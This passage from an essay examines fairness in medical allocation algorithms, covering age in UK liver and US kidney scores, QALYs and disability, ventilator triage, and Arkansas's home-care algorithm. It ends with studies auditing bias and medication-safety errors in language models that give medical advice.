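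It is also unclear how strongly a longer forecast would favour the young. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years from 70 onwards. This analysis also covered only a fixed period, so it understates the gains of people who live for decades after a transplant. Still, the 50-to-69 group gained almost as much as the 30-to-49 group, which suggests that most real choices about who gets a liver are less clear-cut than comparisons like the one above.

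### Waiting times and the official review

Before the national scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver transplant, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that the gap later reached 156 days. If the headline's "four times" is about right, younger patients were then waiting roughly 210 days and older patients roughly 50, so the gap would have grown mostly because older patients' waits got shorter.

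NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. The evidence that it saves lives is positive but modest. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that, before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves lives, but suspect that this is because it identifies urgent cases better or shares livers nationally.

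Death rates on the waiting list also became similar across age groups. An auditor comparing deaths would conclude that the scheme had made allocation fairer, while one comparing waiting times would conclude the opposite. Neither comparison measures the years lost when someone dies at 30, or how waiting affects people who survive it. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work. The organisations asked NHSBT to consider quality of life and to give more weight to years gained beyond the first five.

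According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a draft of the official review instead recommended a score based on need, which would include quality of life, and said that age should not be an unadjusted variable. Patients would also get an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own scores. In December 2025, NHSBT's medical director for transplantation reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, would help lead its implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*).

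A score based on need would no longer aim to save the most years of life, so it would not favour young patients simply for being young. Removing age could also make the score less accurate about urgency, much as removing race makes diabetes models underestimate Asian Americans' risk. Narayanan and colleagues are wary of removing age for similar reasons. They suggest collecting better data, or constraining the algorithm so that the mix of ages among liver recipients matches what society thinks is right, which would require someone to decide what that mix is.

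### Fair innings and whole lives

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris set out the best-known argument for favouring the young. On this "fair innings" view, everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years, and anything beyond that is a bonus. If doctors can save only one of two people, they should choose the one who has not yet had a fair innings. This version gives no reason to choose between our two liver patients, since both are under 70.

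Harris doubted the argument. People who want to go on living lose everything by dying, whether they are 30 or 80, and Harris thought this gave them equal claims. On that view, an age limit seems to treat older people's lives as worth less.

Defenders of fair innings can reply that they are comparing how much life people have already had, without judging the value of what remains. That reply seems right, but a fixed age limit is still crude. A limit of 70 would treat people aged 69 and 71 very differently, and it would ignore the decades of serious illness that someone aged 71 may have lived through.

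The economist Alan Williams (1997) proposed a more gradual version, which gives extra weight to health gains for people who are likely to fall short of a normal span of healthy life. On this view, the 30-year-old liver patient has a much stronger claim, because without a transplant he would die at 31, while the other patient would die at 65. Williams's version also helps people who can expect shorter lives because of poverty, like Ben in the lung screening example, who lost his scan because he had fewer years to gain. But it would also, awkwardly, give men more weight than women, because men die younger.

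Norman Daniels reached a similar conclusion by arguing from prudence. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), he asks how people would spread a fixed amount of health care over their own lives if they did not know how old they were. They might give up some expensive treatment in very old age to improve their chances of reaching old age at all. A rule that favours younger patients would then be no more unfair than saving money at one stage of life to spend at another. The argument holds only if the rule applies throughout people's lives and society is otherwise fair.

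### Why age differs from race

If a health service always treats 30-year-olds better than 70-year-olds, people who live equally long get equal treatment over their lives, because each can benefit at 30 and lose out at 70. A rule that favours one race does not even out in this way, because people do not move from one race to another as they age.

This argument is much stronger for rules that favour the young than for rules that favour the old. People who are 65 have already been 30, but a patient who dies on the liver list at 30 won't reach 65, so the idea that people's treatment evens out over a lifetime can't justify the UK score.

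A rule that favours the young can be unfair when it is new, because it disadvantages someone who turns 70 in the year it begins and never benefited from it. The argument for such a rule also does not excuse wrong predictions. If a model predicts that older patients will die sooner than they actually would, livers will go to the wrong people, and those who die waiting cannot benefit from any later advantage.

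### Kidneys, hearts and pandemic triage

The US kidney network uses age to match the best organs with the people likely to live longest. Since 2014, it has given each adult candidate an expected post-transplant survival (EPTS) score, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Candidates in the top fifth get priority for the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest. For a candidate over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the raw score is

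0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

and a lower score means longer expected survival. After two years on dialysis, a 30-year-old scores about 0.58 and a 65-year-old about 2.23. The 30-year-old would need more than 500 years of dialysis to score as badly as the 65-year-old. But the score gives no priority for the other four-fifths of kidneys, so older candidates still have a reasonable chance of a transplant. This compromise seems easier to defend than the liver score, because it states openly which organs go to people with longer to live.

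On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that urgently ill children in the UK would get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026)). Adults had previously come first for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and urgent children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adults. NHSBT expects the change to increase children's heart transplants by a third. People can support the change without believing in fair innings, because few children become donors and older children can often use an adult's heart.

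The Covid-19 pandemic forced hospitals to plan how to choose between patients who needed the same ventilator. In March 2020, Italy's society of intensive care doctors said an age limit for admission to intensive care might become necessary. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh instead ranked patients mainly by their chances of survival, and used broad age bands only to break ties, with younger patients first. In England, official guidance first told doctors to assess every adult for frailty on admission. Within days, after objections about its effect on disabled people, a revision limited the frailty scale to patients over 65 without stable long-term disabilities. Frailty is a better guide than age to whether a particular 75-year-old will survive intensive care. The Pittsburgh tie-breaker applies only when patients' medical prospects are about equal, so it uses age as a reason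 in itself rather than to predict survival.

### What the law permits

In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. It allows them to use age when their normal operation requires it. Under the health department's regulations, this applies only when age stands in for another characteristic that the programme needs to measure, age is a reasonable measure of that characteristic, and measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

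Age as a predictor can pass this test. Nobody can directly measure how long a kidney patient will live after a transplant, so the EPTS score has a good defence for using age to estimate it. A blanket age limit for intensive care is harder to justify if doctors can easily assess frailty. The fair innings argument fits the test worst because it counts age itself rather than using it as a proxy. However, the regulations presume that special benefits for children are acceptable. The federal rule on decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210, also requires hospitals to look for tools that use age.

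An earlier proposal for the kidney system would have matched most kidneys to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age, but the network dropped it over concerns that it would breach the 1975 Act.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 has banned age discrimination in health services since 2012, but it allows even direct age discrimination if this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It allows no such justification for direct race discrimination. In services, the age ban protects only adults, so an adult could use it to challenge the liver score, but children waiting for hearts could not have used it to challenge the old rules. Saving lives is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the five-year limit is proportionate. A limit chosen for lack of data becomes harder to defend as longer records become available.

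## When may an algorithm count a patient's disability?

Disability can raise a patient's need for care, in which case treating everyone identically is unfair. Some intensive care units, for instance, put a patient on a ventilator for a trial period and continue only if the patient improves. People with certain disabilities take longer to respond, so HHS said in its 2024 rule on disability discrimination that hospitals may have to give them more time. But disability can also lower a patient's rank when an algorithm ranks patients by predicted benefit, either because the patient will probably die sooner or because the algorithm counts each year of life with a disability as worth less.

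Unlike a rule that favours the young, a rule that disfavours people born with cerebral palsy can't even out over a lifetime.

### How QALYs count disability

Health economists often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. They give each state of health a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead. One way to find the weight is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid the state. Someone who sees no difference between ten years in that state and six in full health gives it a weight of 0.6. If a treatment adds years without changing their quality, then

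QALYs gained = years added × weight

Suppose two people need the same operation, which would give each of them ten more years. One is otherwise in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a permanent disability with a quality-of-life weight of 0.6 and gains 6. At $600,000, the operation costs $60,000 per QALY for the first patient and $100,000 for the second. A payer with a limit of $80,000 per QALY would fund only the first.

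Health services usually apply QALYs to whole treatments and rarely compare two individuals in this way. The effect is therefore strongest for drugs that extend the lives of people with a disabling disease. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, objects that QALYs undervalue such drugs and that insurers use QALYs to decide what to cover.

QALYs can also favour disabled people. A treatment that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years produces 2 QALYs without extending their life, and a patient in full health can't gain any from it.

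### Double jeopardy

John Harris made the best-known objection to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). He argued that a disabled person has already suffered one misfortune, and that ranking patients by QALYs then gives that person lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. He called this double jeopardy. Harris rejected ranking patients by how long they are expected to live as well as by their quality of life.

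Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995). They accepted that QALYs can give disabled people lower priority but denied that this is unjust. They asked what self-interested people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. If only one operation is available, a person with an even chance of being either of the two patients above can expect 5 QALYs if the hospital saves whoever gains most, and 4 if it tosses a coin. A self-interested person would therefore choose the QALY rule, and a rule that everyone would choose in advance seems fair.

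This reply depends heavily on the weight of 0.6. Someone who expected to value life just as much with the disability would count ten years for either patient, and would have no reason to prefer the QALY rule to a coin toss. The reply may also justify choices that few people would accept. If money makes life better, the same reasoning would support saving a rich patient before a poor one with the same illness. Defenders of QALYs can answer that QALYs measure only health, but then they need a reason for leaving out everything else that makes life go well.

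### Whose weights?

Most national weights come from surveys of the general public. One set of British weights comes from a 1990s survey of about 3,000 people. It counts a year with some problems in walking about, and no other problems, as 0.85 of a year in full health. Most respondents had to imagine living in the states they were judging.

People with disabilities often rate their lives much higher than others expect. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger reported that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. But when Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 US doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), 82 per cent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people.

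One argument for using the public's weights anyway is that taxpayers fund much of the care. Another is that people can adapt to a real loss by lowering their expectations. A higher weight based on disabled people's own ratings would also make life-saving treatment look more valuable but treatment of the disability itself look less valuable. If the weight rose from 0.6 to 0.9, ten more years of life with the disability would be worth 9 QALYs instead of 6, but curing it for ten years would be worth 1 QALY instead of 4.

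### Counting every added year equally

The equal value of life-years gained (evLYG) avoids this problem by giving every added year the same value, whoever lives it. It still counts improvements in quality of life during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses drug prices, reports this measure alongside QALYs. ICER values an added year at about 0.85, the average for the US population. The table uses 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

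| What the treatment does | QALYs | evLYG |
|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years at 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Adds ten years and raises their quality from 0.6 to 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Adds seven years at 0.6 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Adds no years but raises ten expected years from 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows now come out equal, which meets the main objection to QALYs. However, the drug in the third row makes a disabled patient's ten added years better than the drug in the second row does, and evLYG gives both drugs the same score. The score also wouldn't fall if side effects made the added years miserable.

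As the fourth row shows, evLYG still ranks a patient lower if a disability shortens their life, because they have fewer years to gain. Harris's objection applies to this as much as to the weights, since the patient still loses priority because of their disability. An algorithm that ranks people by unweighted life-years, as the lung screening model does, can therefore disadvantage disabled people even though it includes no judgement about quality of life.

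A brief from the National Council on Disability describes several other options. One of them, health years in total, adds quality gains to life-years instead of multiplying the two, so it can count the benefit of the better drug in the third row without reducing the value of the years in the second row.

Campaigners disagree about whether evLYG is enough. Families USA (2024), a group that represents health care consumers, asked HHS to state explicitly that measures such as evLYG are not discriminatory, so that public programmes could keep using them to negotiate drug prices. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using QALYs is unlawful even when evLYG appears beside them. That seems right if a payer still bases its decisions on the QALY figure, but the harm is harder to see if the payer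 ignores it.

### Ventilator plans in 2020

When Covid-19 threatened to fill US intensive care units, disability organisations filed complaints with HHS about states' rationing plans. An Alabama plan from 2010 said people with severe intellectual disability or advanced dementia might be poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease. In Washington State, campaigners objected to guidance that told hospitals to consider a patient's loss of physical ability and cognition.

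HHS warned hospitals in March 2020 not to ration care by judging disabled patients' quality of life or worth. Alabama agreed in April to stop using its old criteria, and Pennsylvania revised its plan the same month. Later that year, Tennessee and Utah replaced blanket exclusions with individual assessment. These were settlements, so no court decided to what extent a state may consider disability when rationing care.

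Harder disputes were about how far ahead a hospital may look. Suppose two patients each have a 60 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive if given a ventilator. One has cystic fibrosis and would then live about 15 years, and the other would live about 40. A rule based on short-term survival treats them equally, but a rule based on life-years favours the second patient, whose expected gain is 24 years compared with 9 for the first.

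In the preamble to its 2024 rule, HHS says that in a crisis, a disability should not affect a patient's priority for treatment of a separate condition unless the disability would stop the treatment from working or stop the patient from surviving until discharge or shortly afterwards. HHS favors short-term survival as the test because long forecasts are uncertain and survival far in the future has little to do with a temporary shortage.

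The first reason is good, especially when a doctor has minutes to make the forecast. The second is weaker, because anyone who wants each ventilator to save as many years of life as possible will want that during a temporary shortage too. It is also hard to apply to donor organs, because that shortage is permanent and both the UK liver score and the US kidney score use forecasts that extend years ahead.

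### When a severity score misreads a disability

Limiting the forecast to the short term helps only if the forecast is right. Many states planned to use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores, with a higher total meaning a greater risk of death. The brain score comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors designed for acute brain injuries. The Glasgow scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement, with 15 as the healthy total.

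For example, a man with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak or move on command might come to hospital with pneumonia, fully awake. On the Glasgow Coma Scale, he might get 4 points for opening his eyes, 1 for speech and 4 for pulling away from a painful touch. SOFA, a score of organ failure, converts that total of 9 into 3 points for brain failure. If his lungs and other organs add 5 points, his SOFA score is 8, while a patient with identical pneumonia and no disability scores 5. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy put scores below 6 in the best priority band and scores from 6 to 8 in the next, so he would have lost priority because of his lifelong impairment.

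HHS says that autism can have the same effect on the score, and that hospitals may have to modify such tools to measure what they are supposed to. The obvious correction is to compare patients with their own usual condition. If the man's brain is working as it always has, he gets 0 for that part and his total falls to 5. This comparison requires information that may not be in the chart, and a patient who can't speak may need a relative or carer to supply it.

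The remedy is to fix the measurement, as with pulse oximeters that misread darker skin. Reserving a quota of ventilators for disabled patients would not help the man with cerebral palsy if the score still ranked him behind other disabled patients who could talk.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to recommend a number of hours. The state then replaced that judgement with an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 "resource utilization groups", each with its own allotment of hours.

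*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes an algorithm that gave some people more hours of care and others far fewer. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed and using the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition had not improved, and the nurse could not explain the decision. Small differences in a few assessment answers could change a person's allotment by dozens of hours a month. In one case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

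The software also contained mistakes. The litigation revealed that the vendor had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. Another error, in the coding of cerebral palsy, gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody had noticed, partly because the people affected could not see how the software had calculated their hours.

Even without those mistakes, the method could put people who need quite different amounts of help in the same group, because researchers designed the groups to sort people by the resources their care typically uses. For example, someone living alone may need more help than someone with the same impairments who has a relative at home.

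The courts ruled mainly on procedure, and none found that the algorithm itself discriminated against disabled people. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts, which violated the recipients' right to due process. In a separate case, a state court blocked the algorithm because Arkansas had not properly told the public about the change. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in 2017, and a final ruling against the state came in May 2018. A federal appeals court later denied some officials immunity from damages claims.

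In 2016, a court in Idaho went further and held that the state's formula for setting care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was unreliable enough to violate due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its records when building the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors. The ruling concerned the quality of the numbers, which a clearer notice would not have fixed.

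### Why group metrics serve disability badly

Everyone the Arkansas algorithm assessed was disabled or frail, so comparing disabled with non-disabled people would have revealed nothing. An auditor would have needed to compare people with different disabilities, and to know in advance that cerebral palsy was worth checking.

Combining all disabilities in one group can hide serious errors. For example, a model might miss 12 per cent of non-disabled patients who need an intervention. Among 1,000 disabled patients who need it, the model might miss 10 per cent of the 940 who can speak and half of the 60 who can't. Its overall miss rate for disabled patients would be 12.4 per cent, so it would pass a test of equal opportunity almost perfectly.

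Splitting the group, however, can leave too few patients to estimate error rates precisely. Suppose a hospital tests the model on 20,000 patients, of whom 50 can't speak and five of those need the intervention. If the model misses two of the five, the estimated false negative rate is 40 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from about 5 to 85 per cent. To estimate a true rate of 20 per cent to within 10 points, the hospital would need about 60 patients who can't speak and need the intervention, which would require records on roughly 250,000 patients.

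Deciding who counts as disabled is also hard. In a 2022 test, the US Census Bureau found that 13.9 per cent of people counted as disabled under its existing questions and 8.1 per cent under a proposed new set. After protests, it kept the existing questions. Hall and colleagues compared the two sets in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* (2022), using a survey of people who said they had a disability. The existing questions missed about 20 per cent of them and the new ones about 43 per cent. An auditor who changed the questions could therefore change both the base rate and the apparent error rate, even if nothing about the patients had changed.

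Medical records usually contain little information about what a patient can do. A diagnosis of multiple sclerosis does not show whether someone can climb stairs, and many hospitals don't routinely ask about disability. Research data also have gaps because many trials exclude some disabled people. DeCormier Plosky and colleagues reviewed 97 trial protocols for *Excluding People With Disabilities From Clinical Research* (2022) and found that 42 per cent excluded people with cognitive or intellectual disabilities. A model trained on such trials can predict how those patients respond to treatment only by extrapolating from other patients.

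For these reasons, the individual approach in disability law seems to suit the problem better than a fairness constraint. Under that approach, the question is whether a tool works for a particular patient and, if it doesn't, what would have to change. Developers can do some of this in advance by testing a model on invented cases, such as a patient whose speech has always been impaired, and checking whether the predicted risk changes when it shouldn't. This method doesn't need a large sample, but it finds only the errors that someone thinks to look for.

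### What the 2024 Section 504 rule allows

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule was the first to spell out what this means for measures such as the QALY. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any measure or tool that gives an added year of life less value because of a disability. Hospitals, insurers and state programmes that receive HHS money may not use such a measure or tool to deny disabled people a service or an equal opportunity to get it. They can't avoid the ban by buying the tool from a contractor.

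A hospital would probably break this rule if it allocated operations using an algorithm that counted ten added years of life as six for a disabled patient and ten for a patient without a disability. HHS chose not to ban measures that value changes in quality of life, because these often benefit disabled people by rewarding treatments that help them. But a payer can't use gains in quality of life to offset a discount on life extension. If part of a combined measure discounts disabled people's added years and affects the price or the decision, the whole measure may be unlawful. Academic researchers have more freedom to use QALYs.

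The rule gives much less guidance on cases where a disability really does reduce a treatment's benefit. It lets doctors refuse treatment that is not clinically appropriate for a particular patient, even when the disability is the reason, as long as they don't rely on stereotypes or on a belief that the patient's life is worth less. A medical organisation asked whether an insurer could limit a drug to people without a disability-related marker if studies showed that the drug worked less well in people with the marker. HHS replied that this would depend on the strength of the evidence and on whether the drug was ineffective for them or merely less effective. When an algorithm ranks patients by expected benefit, the treatment is often merely less effective for the lower-ranked patients, so the algorithm's legal status is uncertain.

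Predictions about how patients will cope need similar care. HHS investigated a medical centre that had allegedly refused to consider an autistic person for a heart transplant, partly because staff expected problems with aftercare. In 2019 the centre agreed to reassess the patient and take available support into account. A model that predicts whether patients will take their medication after a transplant could repeat the error if its data include a patient's autism but not the fact that a parent manages the pills.

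One state attorney general worried that the ban on discounting the value of extending disabled people's lives might imply that other discriminatory algorithms were lawful. HHS answered that a tool can comply with that ban and still violate other parts of the rule, such as the provision against eligibility criteria that unnecessarily screen out disabled people.

HHS's changes in 2026 left these provisions in place. In May, its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave organisations more time to make websites and apps accessible. On 30 October, HHS issued a final rule that excludes gender dysphoria from Section 504's definition of disability unless it has a physical cause. DREDF (2026) argues that this exclusion contradicts most court decisions and that an agency can't change the statute. The proposal for the rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination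 on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2025), sought to revise only the paragraph on that exclusion and left the sections on medical treatment and value assessment unchanged.

The most important change for home-care algorithms came on 23 September 2026, when a federal judge in Texas approved a settlement that struck out the 2024 rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate, usually at home rather than in an institution. According to DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), the order does not affect the rest of the rule. The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Supreme Court's *Olmstead* decision still protect people from unnecessary institutionalisation, but the federal government is now less likely to enforce that protection. NPR's *Trump administration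 reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department stopped defending the regulations and asked the court to remove them. If an algorithm cuts a person's hours so far that a nursing home is the only alternative, they can still sue, but probably without the government's help.

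## Do language models treat patients differently only when they should?

Doctors and patients also ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for medical advice. An LLM reads a description of the patient and writes a recommendation, usually without a risk score, and nobody sets a threshold for it. The patient's age, sex or race can appear anywhere in the description, or only indirectly, through a name or a remark about a due date. Developers could take race out of the kidney equation by refitting it without one term, but an LLM has no single term for race that they could remove.

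How an LLM handles group differences depends mostly on its training. It first learns from a vast amount of text, which contains both good medicine and old stereotypes. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly and that follow written guidelines, which typically discourage prejudice. This second stage is unlikely to specify, for each drug, when a patient's age or sex should matter.

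An LLM can go wrong in two ways, and fixing one can make the other worse. It can let an irrelevant characteristic change its advice, for example by suggesting an opioid for a White patient with a broken leg and only paracetamol for a Black patient in the same pain. Or it can ignore a relevant characteristic, for example by recommending the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient, or aspirin to a feverish child, who could develop a rare but dangerous reaction.

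### When an irrelevant characteristic changes the advice

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's social background, and collected over 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

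*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that answers from one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication than men.

In the most detailed audit of gender, *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026), Young and Matthews added invented first names to real emergency records from a Boston hospital. They then made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a matching name, which gave 9,346 pairs. Five models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to ignore demographics, and a "blind" prompt that removed the patient's name, age and gender.

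| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Times the woman was rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Different ratings when told to ignore demographics | Different ratings with the blind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 34.3% | 13.5% |
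| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 48.9% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. A calibration check would have missed this, because women and men with the same DeepSeek rating were admitted to hospital at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio to 1.10 but hardly changed DeepSeek's bias, and it made two of the models far less consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models agree less with the hospital's ratings, and Gemini put 93 per cent of patients in the most urgent category.

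In the last column of the table, name, age and gender have been removed, so the two versions of a case should be almost word for word the same, yet Nemotron still rated 63.5 per cent of pairs differently. Some models may give different answers to the same question, which is a simpler explanation than Young and Matthews's view that the blinding failed. If so, much of Nemotron's 43.8 per cent probably has nothing to do with gender. DeepSeek changed its answers about as often with the blind prompt as without it, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Gender therefore seems to have affected which patient DeepSeek rated as less urgent, but not how often its ratings differed.

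Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this inconsistency directly. They gave six models the same 16 invented cases several times, with identical wording, and compared yes-or-no decisions such as whether to give an opioid. Two runs of the same model produced different decisions 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability p for one version of a patient and q for the other. The two answers differ with probability

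p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is how often the model's answers differ when the same version is repeated, averaged over the two versions. Only the second term comes from the patient's group. If the model recommends an opioid 50 per cent of the time for a White patient and 40 per cent for a Black patient, the answers differ in 50 per cent of pairs. Inconsistency alone would produce a difference in 49 per cent, so this serious racial gap adds only one percentage point. The gap is much easier to see if the auditor counts the two directions of disagreement separately, because only the White patient gets the opioid in 30 per cent of pairs, and only the Black patient in 20 per cent.

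### When a model ignores a relevant characteristic

Most fairness tests for LLMs can't detect when a model wrongly treats groups the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 assumed groups should get the same treatment. The paper introduces 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. Half the questions call for a distinction. Some are about facts, such as which religious minorities could claim asylum from a given country. Others are about norms, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

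Two scores measure whether a model treats groups differently only when it should. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model drew a distinction where none was called for. For example, on a test with 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and 1,000 that don't, a model that gets 600 of the first kind right and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of the second scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. A model that always treats groups the same scores zero for difference awareness and has no contextual awareness score, because the calculation would divide by zero.

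Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models common bias-reduction prompts, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, with the prompt added, that neither sex was.

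Newer models have the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including three from 2026, on the four sets of questions about norms. The table shows those three models' difference awareness before and after a follow-up prompt that gave them a chance to correct any bias.

| Questions about | GPT-5.6-Luna | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
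|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 1% | 38% → 41% | 42% → 21% |
| Harmful phrases | 27% → 12% | 13% → 49% | 50% → 33% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 25% | 12% → 7% | 29% → 27% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 12% | 56% → 39% | 63% → 37% |

Ten of the twelve scores fell. The "after" scores are averages across three prompts, one of which only repeated the question, so asking the question twice may explain part of the fall.

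Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy is to have the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness on affirmative action from 77 to 90 per cent. But the model decided that group membership mattered in 97 per cent of the questions, when it should have been half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60 to 52 per cent. When the researchers told it whether group membership mattered in each question, accuracy rose to 86 per cent, so the model's main difficulty on these questions was making that decision correctly.

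Retraining can also help. *DART* (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. Some of the gains came with more harmful written explanations, which needed a separate repair step.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to medicine. Wang and colleagues left out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and some of the answers they count as correct are political judgements. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with those answers, whereas the danger of isotretinoin in pregnancy is not in dispute.

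### Evidence from drug advice

Studies of drug safety are closer to the pregnancy example. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) tested whether language models could tell if a drug was unsafe in pregnancy or for children of a given age. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B did fairly badly, but a system that looked up drug information before answering reached 97 per cent accuracy on the pregnancy questions.

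Making models larger doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that increasing model size improved accuracy on what drugs treat by 18.3 percentage points, but accuracy on who must not take them by only 5.0. Ordinary text mentions the dangers less often than the uses. When a passage did state a danger, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit.

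*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) studied 277 English patients and found that the main cause of failure was poor reasoning about context rather than missing knowledge. A common mistake was applying standard guidelines without adjusting them for the individual. *RxSafeBench* (2025) found in simulated consultations that models also do worse when a risk is implied rather than stated, so a patient who mentions shopping for a cot may be at more risk than one who writes "I am pregnant".

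The differences between models are large. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, 12.8 per cent of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe advice or left out something essential to safety, compared with 47.5 per cent from GPT-5.4 and 90.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't show that training against prejudice causes dangerous prescriptions. A model may recommend a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy because it lacks information about the risk, or because it has learned to treat all patients alike. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing a model's drug advice with and without a bias-reduction prompt.

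### What the swap test can and cannot show

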